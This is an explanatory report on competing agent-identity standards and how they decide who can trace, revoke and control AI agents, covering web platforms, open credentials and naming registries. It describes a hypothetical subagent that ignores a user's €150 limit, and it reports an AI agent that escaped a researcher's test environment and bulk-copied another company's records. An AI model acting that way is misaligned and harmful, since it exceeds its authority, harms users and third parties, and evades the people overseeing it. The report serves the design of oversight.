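# How standards contests for agent identity could shape who can oversee AI

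## Agents, credentials, and the powers to trace and revoke

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as web requests, purchases or calls to other software, toward a goal someone else has set. When a site receives a request from an agent, the site's operator usually wants to know which agent sent it, which person or company the agent acts for, and what they have allowed it to do. Agent-identity standards are the formats and rules that let an agent provide this information in a form the site can check.

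Several rival standards for agent identity are in development, and the choice between them affects who can find the people behind an agent and who can stop it. One camp would leave these powers with the web platforms that filter traffic and keep lists of recognised agents. Another would spread them among anyone who can issue an open credential, and a third would give them to public registers and regulators. A fourth would let agents prove they are in good standing without disclosing who they or their users are.

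### The parties around an agent

The model developer trains the AI model. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent, and usually writes its instructions and connects its tools. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The relying party is the site, service or other agent that receives a request and must decide whether to accept it. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, an AI lab that offers its own shopping agent is both developer and operator.

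Technical documents do not always distinguish between the roles. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025), a proposal to extend a common login protocol to agents, uses the term "agent provider" for an organisation that creates, trains, deploys or hosts the agent. A token that names the provider could therefore name either the lab that trained the model or the small firm that runs the agent. The firm can shut the agent down, but the lab can at most cut off access to the model, and only if the firm has not downloaded the model's weights.

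Agents also start other agents. A subagent is an agent that another agent calls. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that the label describes a position, not a type of software. The same program can serve a user directly in one task and work as a subagent in another. The delegation chain is the sequence of grants that passes authority from the user to the agent and on to further agents.

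### Signatures, credentials, tokens and attestation

Nearly every scheme for agent identity relies on public-key signatures. The signer's software creates two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a message, such as an agent's web request, the software combines the message with the private key to produce a short string of data, the signature. The checker then runs a second calculation on the message, the signature and the public key. This calculation succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature and nobody has altered the message since. But it does not show who holds the private key, and a fraudster can create a valid pair of keys in an instant, so someone has to vouch for the link between a key and a name.

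A credential supplies that link. It is a signed statement about an agent, such as that a certain company runs the agent with a certain key. In the *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025) from W3C, the consortium that writes many of the web's standards, an issuer creates the credential, a holder keeps and presents it, and a verifier checks it. In W3C's example, a university issues a degree to a graduate. An employer who checks the degree must already have some reason to trust the university. The party or key that a verifier trusts without further proof is the root of trust.

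A delegated token gives an agent permission, whereas a credential describes the agent. Agents commonly obtain these tokens through OAuth 2.0, the framework behind the web page where you approve an app's request to read your calendar. The user logs in to an authorisation server and approves a list of permissions. The server gives the agent a token that contains or refers to those permissions, usually with an expiry time, and the agent presents the token with each request.

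*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways of writing such a token. Under impersonation, the token names only the user, so the service cannot tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, it names both, the user as "subject" and the agent as "actor". An agent or subagent can also exchange one token for another that suits the next service, and the server issuing the new token can nest the earlier actors inside it as a history. But when a service decides whether to grant access, it must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only".

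Remote attestation answers a further question, namely what software sits behind the key. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, divide the work among three roles:

- The attester, typically the machine on which the software runs, measures that software and signs the result as evidence.
- The verifier compares the evidence with known good values and issues a verdict.
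- The relying party reads the verdict and applies its own policy to it.

The verifier's verdict can reach relying parties in two ways. In the "passport" model, the attester collects the verdict from the verifier and shows it to relying parties. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier for a verdict. The evidence can cover firmware, operating system, application code and security settings, according to *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards.

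Each layer of a machine can measure the next. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the machine, and that program measures the core of the operating system. Nothing measures the lowest layer, so the verifier normally relies on the manufacturer to vouch for it. Attestation thus makes chip and device makers possible roots of trust for agents.

None of these tools predicts behaviour. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that confirms what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Hostile text on a web page can also redirect an agent just after it has passed every check. Tracing and revocation matter in large part because they can still be used after the initial checks have failed.

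### Software, instance, operator, user

A question like "which agent was it?" has at least four possible answers, and people often mistake one for another.

The software is the program, which Otsuka and colleagues split further into the trained model and its configuration, such as its instructions and tools. The running instance is one execution of that program on one machine. It is often short-lived, and perhaps one of thousands running at once. The operator and the user are each legally a company or person. When an agent overspends, an engineer can use the software's identity to help look for a flaw and the instance's identity to find the right log, but only the operator or the user could have to pay.

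Organisations often give agents no identity of their own. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for software, and the rest let agents use credentials meant for people. When agents share a key, no one can tell from the key recorded in a log which agent acted.

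An identifier may also not be traceable to anyone. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes this flaw in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular way to connect agents to tools. MCP let any client register itself automatically and receive an identifier. Where the registration page was public, that identifier could not be traced to a developer or company.

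Recording everything about everyone would be a crude remedy, and services seldom need it. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) notes that knowing which software sent a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent has permission without learning who granted it. To illustrate the privacy risk, Flanagan describes a traveller whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a set price and gets the traveller to a job interview without the current employer finding out. A site that could tie those details to a name would learn far more than it could from a record of visits to airline pages.

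### Four powers, and five acts called revocation

Control over agents comes down to four powers, which different parties can hold.

The power to issue lets its holder decide which agents or operators get a credential or a place in a directory of recognised agents or operators and their keys. Where relying parties insist on the credential, refusing to issue it effectively excludes the agent or operator. The power to trace is the ability to link an action to the agent, its operator and the person or company legally responsible. It requires both records and the right to see them, and the records are often split among several companies. The power to revoke is the ability to withdraw a credential or permission so that relying parties stop accepting the agent.

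The power to change the rules is easier to overlook. Whoever holds it decides what evidence counts, which issuers are acceptable and what a token must contain. In Birkholz and colleagues' design, the verifier's owner writes the policy for judging evidence. By tightening that policy, the owner can exclude a class of agents without revoking any credentials.

Revocation itself needs care, because people use the word for five different acts.

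| Act | Who can do it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One site blocks the agent | The relying party | The agent's work on every other site |
| A shared list drops the agent | Whoever keeps the list | Access to sites that ignore the list or hold an old copy |
| The issuer withdraws the credential | The issuer | Access to sites that do not check its current status |
| The authorisation server cancels a delegated token | The server, often at the request of the user or the agent's software | Tokens that services check without asking the server, and tokens already passed down the chain |
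| Someone stops the running process | The operator or its hosting company | Other instances, subagents elsewhere and payments already made |

Of these powers, cancelling a token has the most exceptions. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request that software can send to a server to cancel a token. The server must first confirm that the token belongs to the requester, so a hotel or a regulator cannot use this route to cancel someone else's token.

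How soon a cancellation takes effect depends on the type of token. Some tokens are only reference numbers that a service must check with the server at every request, so cancellation takes effect at the next request. Others contain the permissions, so the service never contacts the server. A cancelled token of this kind can keep working until it expires, unless the server and the service have set up a separate channel for communicating cancellations. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived tokens as an alternative, which limits the delay.

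Subagents make the delay worse. Jones and colleagues specify that exchanging one token for another creates no tight link between the two, and they leave it to each implementation whether revoking the old token affects the new one. South calls revocation in such chains largely unsolved. Some newer tokens let holders create a narrower token from their own without contacting the issuer, so no central party may know how many copies exist. South lists partial remedies, including a protocol that broadcasts security events to other services and a cap on the number of operations a token allows. South also distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its registration. An agent that stays registered keeps its standing relationships with other systems, so it remains a dormant threat.

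### A hotel booking, seen from four places

Suppose a user asks an AI travel agent to book a hotel room in Lisbon for no more than €150 a night, with free cancellation. The travel agent picks a hotel and starts a subagent, run by a second company, to make the payment. The subagent pays €210 a night for a room that the user cannot cancel.

The user sees the original request, a confirmation and later a charge on a card statement. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a similar case in which a traveller asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Three agents took part, and the traveller cannot tell which was at fault, even to ask for a refund.

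The operator of the travel agent can see the user's request, the agent's choices and the task it handed over, if the operator kept logs. It cannot see what happened inside the second company. If the travel agent passed on the €150 limit and the subagent ignored it, the first operator's log shows a correct instruction and a wrong result, but none of the steps between them.

The token determines what the hotel sees. Under impersonation, it sees only the user. An agent that clicks through a website's pages looks much the same, and South judges such an agent nearly impossible to tell from a person. Under delegation, the hotel sees the user and the subagent, and may or may not see the travel agent between them.

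The card issuer sees a charge with a merchant and an amount. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that payment logs typically record only that a payment took place, with no clear link to what the user wanted or approved. South describes a protocol from Google that would add such a link. It records the user's instruction in one signed document and the specific purchase in another. An agent with advance permission may produce the purchase document only if the purchase meets the exact terms of the instruction. Anyone who held both documents could see that a €210 purchase exceeded a €150 limit.

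The trail first breaks where the travel agent hands over to the subagent. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that each exchange in a chain can be valid while no common standard makes the whole path usable for access decisions or audit. They propose that participants sign their own steps, with settings for how much of the chain each recipient sees. Their example for the narrowest setting, in which the recipient sees only the current actor, is a bank's wire-payment pipeline. In payments, then, one party may want the full chain while another has reason to hide it.

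Delegation between companies is another weak point. IETF's draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that the receiving organisation must judge authority that rests on another organisation's root of trust, generally with no prior agreement between the two. In the example, the hotel must decide whether to trust an authorisation server it may never have dealt with.

Kühlewind and Birkholz would repair the trail by having the user's software, each agent and each service keep their own signed records under a shared identifier, so that an auditor could combine the records later. They concede that this fails if a service refuses to keep records or if all the operators collude. The shared identifier would also let services connect a user's activities, which is the danger Flanagan describes. The audit would help with the refund, but it would come too late to prevent the payment.

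Suppose the subagent obtains its own self-contained token at 9:55, valid for one hour, and at 10:00 the user becomes suspicious and cancels the travel agent's access. Unless the servers are set up to pass the cancellation on, the subagent can keep making payments until 10:55. A one-minute token would expire at 9:56, but the subagent would have to return to the server for each new one.

### Approval and adoption

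Standards compete when several specifications are designed to do the same job and the parties would gain from settling on one. A specification can win in two ways, and it can win in one without the other. One way is formal approval, in which a standards body accepts the text. At the IETF, anyone may submit a draft, a working group may adopt it, and after further review the IETF may publish it as a standard. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has come part of the way. A working group adopted the draft, and by September 2026 a working-group version had replaced it. The July text (short title *AI-Auth*, IETF, 2026) applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol.

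In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on tracing agents. The IETF declined on 6 July, but Flanagan reports that a session under that name took place at a later meeting, IETF 127 in San Francisco.

Adoption can come well before any of this. A specification that prevails because most people use it is a de facto standard, whether or not a standards body has approved it. South found that MCP was ahead of its rivals in adoption, even though its first design included no means of authentication. Its developers added that later, after users pointed out the need.

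Network effects help to explain such leads. A credential becomes more useful to hotels as more agents carry it, and more useful to operators as more hotels check it. An early lead can therefore grow for reasons unrelated to how well the standard protects users or helps an investigator.

Once a format wins, it is hard to displace, because relying parties that have built their checks, logs and contracts around it must rebuild them to accept another. Otsuka and colleagues already find commercial products with incompatible credential formats and roots of trust, and South warns that proprietary systems would force developers to build one-off connections repeatedly. South also describes gateways that reduce this work by exchanging a detailed agent token for the older credential a service expects, so the service doesn't have to rebuild its systems. However, the company that runs such a gateway can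 see and refuse every request that passes through it.

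## The case for web platforms and directory owners

Cloudflare runs servers that receive requests to its clients' websites, filter out attacks and pass the rest on. Supporters of the platforms argue that companies in this position, along with companies that host agents, should vouch for agents that behave well and block those that don't. Cloudflare has argued this in a series of posts, and it also sells tools for controlling access. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) offers site owners ways to see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access.

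### Why the companies in the middle want the job

More than half of the traffic to sites on Cloudflare is now automated, and agents are the fastest-growing part of it. According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in June 2026 that bots had overtaken people on the internet, which he had not expected until late 2027.

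A single site sees very little of this traffic. If an agent tests stolen card numbers at a thousand shops, a few at each, every shop sees a handful of failed payments, while a company that carries traffic for all of them can see the pattern. That company can also refuse the agent's next request without waiting for the agent's operator to cooperate or for a regulator to open a case. A regulator would usually learn of the problem later and would still need someone carrying the traffic to block the agent.

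Cloudflare's reach also gives it leverage over agent operators. In *Your site, your rules*, a Cloudflare post of July 2026, Lee and Becker write that more than 20% of web domains are behind the company, and they call the loss of trusted status across those domains "a deterrent with teeth". That is far from the whole web, but an operator whose agent shops or books for the public could hardly do without trusted status there.

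Hosting companies are closer still to the agent. Browserbase, which provides remote browsers for AI applications, wants to sign requests from its customers' agents to "assert the good intentions" of those agents. A host has an account for each customer and can stop an agent's process, whereas Cloudflare can only block the agent's requests. However, a host earns its money from the customers it vouches for.

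Bryan Becker developed the argument further on 5 November 2026 in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (Cloudflare, 2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Becker treats a hosted agent as an intermediary because the site sees the agent instead of the user. VPNs and cloud browsers also hide the user, but a site could once block them and ask people to switch them off. Becker argues that this stops working when most traffic comes from agents. The site must then decide whether to trust an intermediary without knowing who is behind it. It also bears the cost when a customer disputes an order, or when an agent reads an article and nobody sees the ads.

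Becker's answer is the "Intermediation Principle", which holds that the business relationship between users and sites, and each party's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". Under this principle, a hotel should be able to recognise a returning guest, or turn away one who has cheated it, just as if the guest had come to the site directly. The agent and its operator must be accountable too, "because an Agent can do what no User could", such as work around the clock and do many things in parallel.

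The principle does not specify who should vouch for agents. Cloudflare has announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies, including the IETF, but Rijo notes that the company has not named the members. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether users or small agent developers are represented. Becker's proposals mainly concern agents that run on a company's servers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. An agent that runs on the user's own computer, such as OpenClaw, has no hosting company to vouch for it.

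### How an agent signs a request

The platforms' main technical tool is Web Bot Auth, a protocol that Cloudflare proposed and an IETF working group has adopted. Lohe and Allen write in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard also use it in their schemes for shopping agents.

Before Web Bot Auth, sites identified bots mostly by their user-agent string and internet address. The user-agent string is a line of text in which software names itself, and any other software can copy it. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that cloud customers share addresses and providers reassign them, so a list of trusted addresses soon goes out of date.

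Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a public-key signature. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, the company's instructions for operators, sets out the preparation:

1. The operator generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed path on a domain it controls. It signs the directory with the private key, so that nobody can copy the file and register it as their own.
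3. The operator logs in to Cloudflare and submits the directory's address for review.

The agent then attaches three header fields, which are labelled lines of data, to each request. Signature-Agent gives the address of the key directory. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with the key's identifier, the signing time and an expiry time. Signature contains the signature.

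The agent must sign at least the domain name of the site it is visiting, so a signature made for one hotel's site fails at another's. Cloudflare also requires the agent to sign the Signature-Agent field. Signing the page's path is optional. The signature protects the body of a message only if the agent adds and signs a digest, a short string computed from the body.

With the minimum signature, someone who copied the three fields could attach them to a different request to the same site. Short expiry times limit this risk. The IETF draft recommends an expiry no more than 24 hours ahead, while Cloudflare says a minute is often enough. An agent can also include a nonce, a one-time value that would let the checker detect a reused signature. Cloudflare recommends a nonce but does not check it, so it relies on short expiry times.

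To check a request, the site or the company in front of it fetches the public key from the directory and runs the calculation. It keeps a copy of the key, called a cache, so it doesn't have to fetch it every time. A company such as Cloudflare can use one copy for all the sites behind it.

A successful check shows only that the request came from someone who holds a private key for that directory. The working group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes from its scope end-user authentication, reputation scores and ways of detecting bots that do not take part. In the Lisbon booking, the hotel could learn which service sent the request, but nothing about the traveller or the €150 limit.

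A site can infer little from a missing signature, at least for now. Rijo reports that Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises sites to keep address checks as the default.

### What happens when someone steals a key

Web Bot Auth has no command for revoking a key. The operator can only delete the key from its directory, and Rijo notes that the deletion takes effect at each checker when its cache next refreshes. Until then, the checker compares signatures with its stored copy of the key, and nothing prompts it to confirm that the key is still valid.

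A checker that caches an operator's key directory can go on accepting a deleted key for many hours. In the sample directory that Cloudflare gives operators, the cache lifetime is 86,400 seconds, or one day. Suppose a checker fetches the directory at 9:55, and at 10:00 the operator learns that someone has stolen its private key, so it deletes the public key from the directory. If the checker keeps its copy for the full day, it will accept the thief's signatures until 9:55 the next morning. Short expiry times on signatures do not help, because the thief can make a new signature for every request.

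Only the operator that controls the directory can delete a key, so a hotel, a user or a regulator would have to ask it to do so. But anyone who checks signatures can stop accepting the directory's address. This favours the platforms, because a company that checks signatures for millions of sites can block an agent on all of them without waiting for the operator to act or for cached keys to expire.

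Rijo also explains that the agent's lasting identifier is the address where the checker found the key, and that the key can change. So an honest operator can replace a stolen key and keep its standing with sites. A blocked operator cannot get back in by changing keys, but it could try again from a new domain.

### How a signature becomes permission

Once a signature has identified the sender, Cloudflare's directory largely determines what that sender may do.

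In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* introduced Cloudflare's "signed agent" category. To qualify, an agent had to take direction from end users in general rather than one company, sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare merged the category into its older list of Verified bots.

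Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two tests for that list. The bot or agent must identify itself honestly, through Web Bot Auth or an older method such as a published list of addresses. It must also refrain from abuse, which includes following robots.txt, a file that sets out what bots may fetch from a site. Cloudflare labels an entry "Direct" if one operator sends all its requests and "Intermediary" if many end users can control it, as with most personal agents.

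Software now does much of the reviewing. Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* reports that yearly submissions have grown about sevenfold since 2023, too many for staff to check by hand. An automated system looks for duplicates, tests whether the operator's claimed method of identification works, and passes doubtful cases to a person. Successful applicants enter BotBase, Cloudflare's database of known bots and agents, which classifies each by what it does. Its categories include "Agent", for visits on a person's behalf, and "Transact", for checkouts and other purchases.

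Until July 2026, Cloudflare's default settings let in bots with Verified status. Now a verified bot gets in only if the site allows its category, and Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September, domains new to Cloudflare would also block the Agent category by default on pages with ads. Owners can change these settings, but many will probably never look at them, so Cloudflare in effect decides for those sites.

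An operator could also pass the review and misbehave later. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), posted on 16 October, introduces a system that keeps checking whether Verified bots follow robots.txt and respond to HTTP 429, the standard request to slow down. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, explains that offenders will drop to lower "trust bands" and that each site will choose the lowest band it accepts. Cloudflare has not set a date for this. The checks measure how agents treat sites, so an agent that follows a site's rules but books a €210 room against its user's instructions would pass.

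Delisting is the heaviest sanction. When a service breaches the policy, Cloudflare removes it from a "global allowlist". Some of the listed breaches involve no bad intent by the service, such as an unpatched vulnerability or an attacker's takeover of its addresses. In the best-known case, Cloudflare took the AI search company Perplexity off the Verified list in August 2025, saying that its observed behaviour was incompatible with sites' preferences. Cloudflare also added rules to detect Perplexity's crawling.

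That case shows how fast a platform can act, since one company gathered the evidence, judged it and imposed the penalty. That speed would be worrying if the evidence were wrong. Delisting also has limits, because a delisted agent can still visit sites that don't use Cloudflare, and Cloudflare's customers can choose to let it in.

### One bad customer behind a shared agent

Delisting is also imprecise when thousands of people use the same agent. Cloudflare acknowledges that blocking an AI platform because of one attacker could shut out honest users "who just want to order pizza". Websites often can't tell the attacker from these users by the signature. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which runs agents for other companies, signs its browser traffic with one service key, although Rijo reports that Amazon plans a separate key for each customer.

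Cloudflare is trying two remedies. The first passes an operator's identity along with the request, so that a site that trusts the operator can keep recognising it even when its requests arrive through other companies. Lee and Becker call this "transitive trust". The existing Forwarded header field would carry the operator's name. Cloudflare describes this as experimental, and its published example names OpenAI but doesn't identify any individual user.

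The second remedy is the Hashed User ID. When a person logs in to a site through an agent, the login passes through Cloudflare, which hashes the username. A hash is a one-way calculation that always turns the same input into the same string of characters. The site can then see everything that one account does and block it without blocking the agent's other users. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* says that the ID is unique to each site, so two sites cannot compare IDs to track a person.

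This is the part of Cloudflare's system closest to the Intermediation Principle, because the hotel can treat the traveller's account the same way whether the traveller or an agent is using it. But it works only where people log in, since someone who books as a guest has no account to hash. A traveller can also get a new ID by opening a second account under another username. Because the ID differs from site to site, a block at one hotel doesn't apply at another. The hotel would need its own account records to find the traveller's name.

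Few sites can use the feature so far. It is in early access for Enterprise customers who buy Cloudflare's bot-management product, and each customer has to switch it on.

### Directories inside a company

The case for giving these powers to whoever keeps the directory is easier to make within a single organisation. A company directory holds the accounts of staff and software, and issues the tokens that let them into email, files and databases. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Okta's product for agents extend such directories to AI agents. A registered agent has its own account, so it no longer needs to borrow an employee's login or use a shared key.

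Cloudflare's *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics* shows what an employer gains from this kind of record, although the product it describes does not list agents. The product identifies the logged-in employee behind each request to an AI service, and the employer can set a spending limit for each person. When an employee reaches the limit, the system blocks further requests or switches to a cheaper model.

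An administrator who disables an agent's account stops the directory from issuing it new tokens. Self-contained tokens already issued may still work until they expire, but the administrator has more control than Cloudflare does over a public agent. The employer often runs the agent as well as the directory, so it can stop the agent itself, and its logs can show which employee instructed the agent.

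This control does not extend to another company's systems. If an employee's travel agent made the Lisbon booking, disabling the agent would not undo the booking and might not stop the second company's subagent. The hotel also cannot see the employer's directory, so it must ask the employer who ordered the room, and the employer may have reasons to refuse.

### The format is open, but the list is private

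Critics accept that anyone may implement Web Bot Auth, but they object to what Cloudflare has built on top of it. The website Agent Community calls the signature "the right move" as a building block, but says the programme that turns signatures into a widely trusted "green light" is "centralized and curated". An operator can follow the protocol and still have its agent turned away by a large part of the web because one company has not approved it.

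Cloudflare replies that it supplies information and that deciding what traffic to allow is, as Laxman writes, "ultimately up to the individual site owner". A site can also ask Cloudflare to switch off its signature check and then check signatures itself. Cloudflare's *BotBase* says that every bot in the database appears, with selected details, in a public directory.

Cloudflare has also helped design an alternative to its own list. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a draft by Cloudflare and Amazon employees, defines a registry as a plain list of web addresses that point to agents' keys or descriptions. Anyone could publish one, even as a file on the code-sharing site GitHub. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that a site can import keys from several registries. A hotel association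 could keep a list of travel-booking agents that its members accept, even if those agents were not on Cloudflare's list.

The registries would help less with tracing. An agent's description can include a name, a web page and contact details, but Guerreiro and colleagues make nearly all of these fields optional, and operators write the entries themselves. A registry's owner may also restrict who can read it. Someone would still have to verify which company was behind an entry, which is what makes a list valuable.

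The reply is more convincing about what sites can do than about what they are likely to do. A large retailer can employ people to compare registries, but a small guesthouse will probably keep the defaults, since it chose Cloudflare partly to avoid such decisions. As long as most sites keep the defaults, an operator needs Cloudflare's approval far more than a place on anyone else's list.

Cloudflare also writes the rules for that approval and can change them. In July 2026 Lee and Becker announced that, from 15 September, sites that block AI training would also block Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's main crawlers, because these collect pages for both search and training. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation, part of a shared model with those three companies, which lets sites stay visible in search while refusing training. Sites may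 well be better off, but Cloudflare is unlikely to work out a designation with a developer that has a single shopping agent.

Small operators may not learn why Cloudflare rejected them. Laxman promises that rejected applicants will see the reason and the steps to fix the problem, but Cloudflare says in its documentation that the dashboard does not show the reason and that applicants should contact support. Neither page offers an appeal to anyone outside the company.

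Lee and Becker also worry that their system of trust may not extend "beyond the users who can afford to be identifiable". They suggest that people and small services that need privacy will require other tools, such as ways to limit the number of requests someone makes without identifying them.

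## The case for open credentials that anyone can issue and check

An operator that Cloudflare rejects has few alternatives. Several standards bodies and foundations want to change that by letting many organisations vouch for agents. They are the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common login standard; two IETF working groups, OAuth and WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments); the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects; the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which runs a global system of company identifiers; and the Decentralized Identity Foundation.

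Their designs differ, but all would build an agent's identity from open standards and let operators choose among issuers. If one issuer turns an operator away, another can accept it, and each site decides which issuers to trust. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced plans for an agent naming system in June, Wei Chen of the network company Infoblox promised "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper". Cloudflare supports the same project, so the camps overlap.

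### Agents that borrow people's logins

Supporters also argue that open credentials would make it clearer who did what. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), which one of its community groups wrote for the US standards agency, describes people giving agents their passwords and tokens. Group members report that private equity firms let AI assistants log in as partners to review merger documents, and that insurers let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then show that a person did the work. The group's main recommendation is to give each agent its own credentials, with a verifiable link to the person or company it acts for.

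A company directory can provide that link for staff, but outsiders can't read it. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes what can happen when an agent reaches another company with nothing to show who runs it. On 30 October 2026, an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment copied records in bulk from a sales tool at WorkOS, which sells login software. WorkOS learned whose agent it was only because the researcher read the company's notice and came forward. Credentials would have helped WorkOS identify the researcher only if the researcher had given the agent one, and they would have kept the agent out only if the tool had refused visitors without one.

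### One request across two companies

The OAuth and WIMSE groups would combine delegated tokens with an identity for the running software. SPIFFE, an open standard for such identities, gives a program a name like spiffe://travel.example/booking-agent. Here, travel.example is the trust domain, meaning the machines and programs under one authority.

Otsuka and colleagues explain that SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, checks facts about a running program, such as its user account and a fingerprint of its code package, before giving it a name. If these facts match the registered values, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or signed token.

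A secure connection identifies only the two programs at its ends, but a request may pass through several gateways. WIMSE therefore adds a proof token, in which the agent uses its own key to sign the details of each request, including the time and a one-time value. Someone who steals a token can't use it without that key. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

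Suppose that company A runs the travel agent in the Lisbon example, company B runs the payment subagent, and the user wants three nights. The permissions should shrink at each step:

1. The user logs in to A's authorisation server and approves the task. The user can do anything with the account, but the travel agent's token covers only searching for hotels and booking one refundable room at up to €150 a night.
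2. The travel agent chooses a hotel and asks A's server to exchange its token for one addressed to B. The permission to search drops out. The new token allows a payment of up to €450 to that hotel, for a refundable room.
3. B's authorisation server checks the signature from A's server and issues a token to the payment subagent. This one allows a single payment of €420, the actual price, within the next ten minutes.
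4. B's payment service checks the token and the subagent's proof that it holds the right key, and then charges the card once.

With these limits in place, B's payment service would reject a €630 charge for three nights in the €210 room. But it relies on the servers to apply the limits correctly. Reece (2026) points out in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that the rule against widening permissions is often just the issuing server's own policy. If B's server wrote €700 by mistake, the payment service would receive a €700 limit with a valid signature. Otsuka and colleagues add that companies have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so B's server might not interpret "refundable" as A intended.

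Reece's draft sets requirements for a solution without choosing one. Any recipient should be able to confirm from the token itself that each step grants no more permission than the one before. The recipient should separately check whether the agent may take this kind of action and whether its user has a right to the particular resource. Otherwise someone could trick a subagent with permission to charge cards into charging another traveller's card.

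For risky actions, Reece would also require a person to approve the exact action, and no agent in the chain could remove that requirement. An approval for €420 would work only once and would not cover €630. CIBA, an OpenID standard, can already send a request to the user's phone while the agent waits. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with autonomous agents, and South warns that people who face thousands of requests will start approving them by reflex.

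### Who vouches for company A?

Each company's own servers are the root of trust for its agents, so company B must decide whether to trust company A's servers. Reece points out that software can fetch A's public keys automatically, but someone still has to establish that the keys belong to A. Once B has done this, A can sign each new key with the old one, so B doesn't have to repeat the check.

The OpenID Foundation group points to OpenID Federation as one way to do this for many companies. A trust anchor (which could be a trade association) signs statements about its members or about intermediaries that vouch for them. B follows the signatures from A up to an anchor it already accepts. The anchor can also limit what a member may issue. The group says B must refuse the request if any of these checks fails, and must not fall back on keys it stored earlier.

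Either company can cancel its own tokens, and A can also stop renewing the travel agent's SPIFFE certificate. A can notify other services using the OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP), which works through a system called shared signals. As soon as A withdraws access, its server sends an event to every service that has subscribed. If the user cancels at 10:00, B could find out within seconds and cancel the subagent's token, instead of leaving it valid for the rest of its ten minutes. But B must have subscribed in advance and must act on the message. A service that has never dealt with A would not receive the event.

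Such a service depends on tokens expiring. The OpenID Foundation group recommends that tokens for most agent tasks last minutes, but its members have seen companies store tokens that last four months.

Reece would have services keep a signed list of cancellations and refuse requests when the list gets too old. With a five-minute limit, a cancelled agent could keep getting access for about five minutes at most. But if the list's publisher went offline for longer than that, services would have to turn away legitimate agents too.

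### A domain name for every agent

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an agent to an internet domain, such as travel.example. CircleID traces the project to GoDaddy, which sells domain names. The Linux Foundation formally took on the project on 10 November 2026, with support from eleven organisations. ANS's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the published specifications as drafts.

Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, set out the design. An agent's name combines its version and its domain, as in ans://v1.0.0.booking.travel.example. Registration has five steps:

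1. The operator sends a registration authority the domain, the version, at least one address where the agent can be reached, and a request for an identity certificate.
2. The authority checks that the operator controls the domain, for example by asking it to publish a set value in the domain's records.
3. The authority obtains an identity certificate for the full name, including the version, from a private certificate authority. The agent also needs an ordinary website certificate for the domain.
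4. The authority enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record that allows additions but no changes.
5. The operator installs the certificates and publishes records under its domain that point to the log entry.

The log uses hashes to expose tampering. Software hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains. Altering an old entry would change the root, which the log's operator signs. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes along the path from that entry to the root. The checker uses them to recompute the root and compares it with the signed one. A proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries.

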